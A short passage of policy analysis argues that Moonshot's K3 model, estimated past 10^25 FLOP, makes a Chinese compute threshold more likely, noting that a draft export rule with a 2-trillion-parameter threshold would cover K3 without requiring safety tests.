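If this explanation is right, a Chinese compute threshold has become more likely now that K3 has very probably passed 10^25 FLOP. The only model-size threshold officials have proposed since K3's release is the 2 trillion parameters in the export draft. The draft came three months after the release and would cover K3, which suggests that large domestic models do prompt officials to set size thresholds. However, this threshold is meant to keep valuable technology in the country, and the draft would not require Moonshot to run any safety tests.
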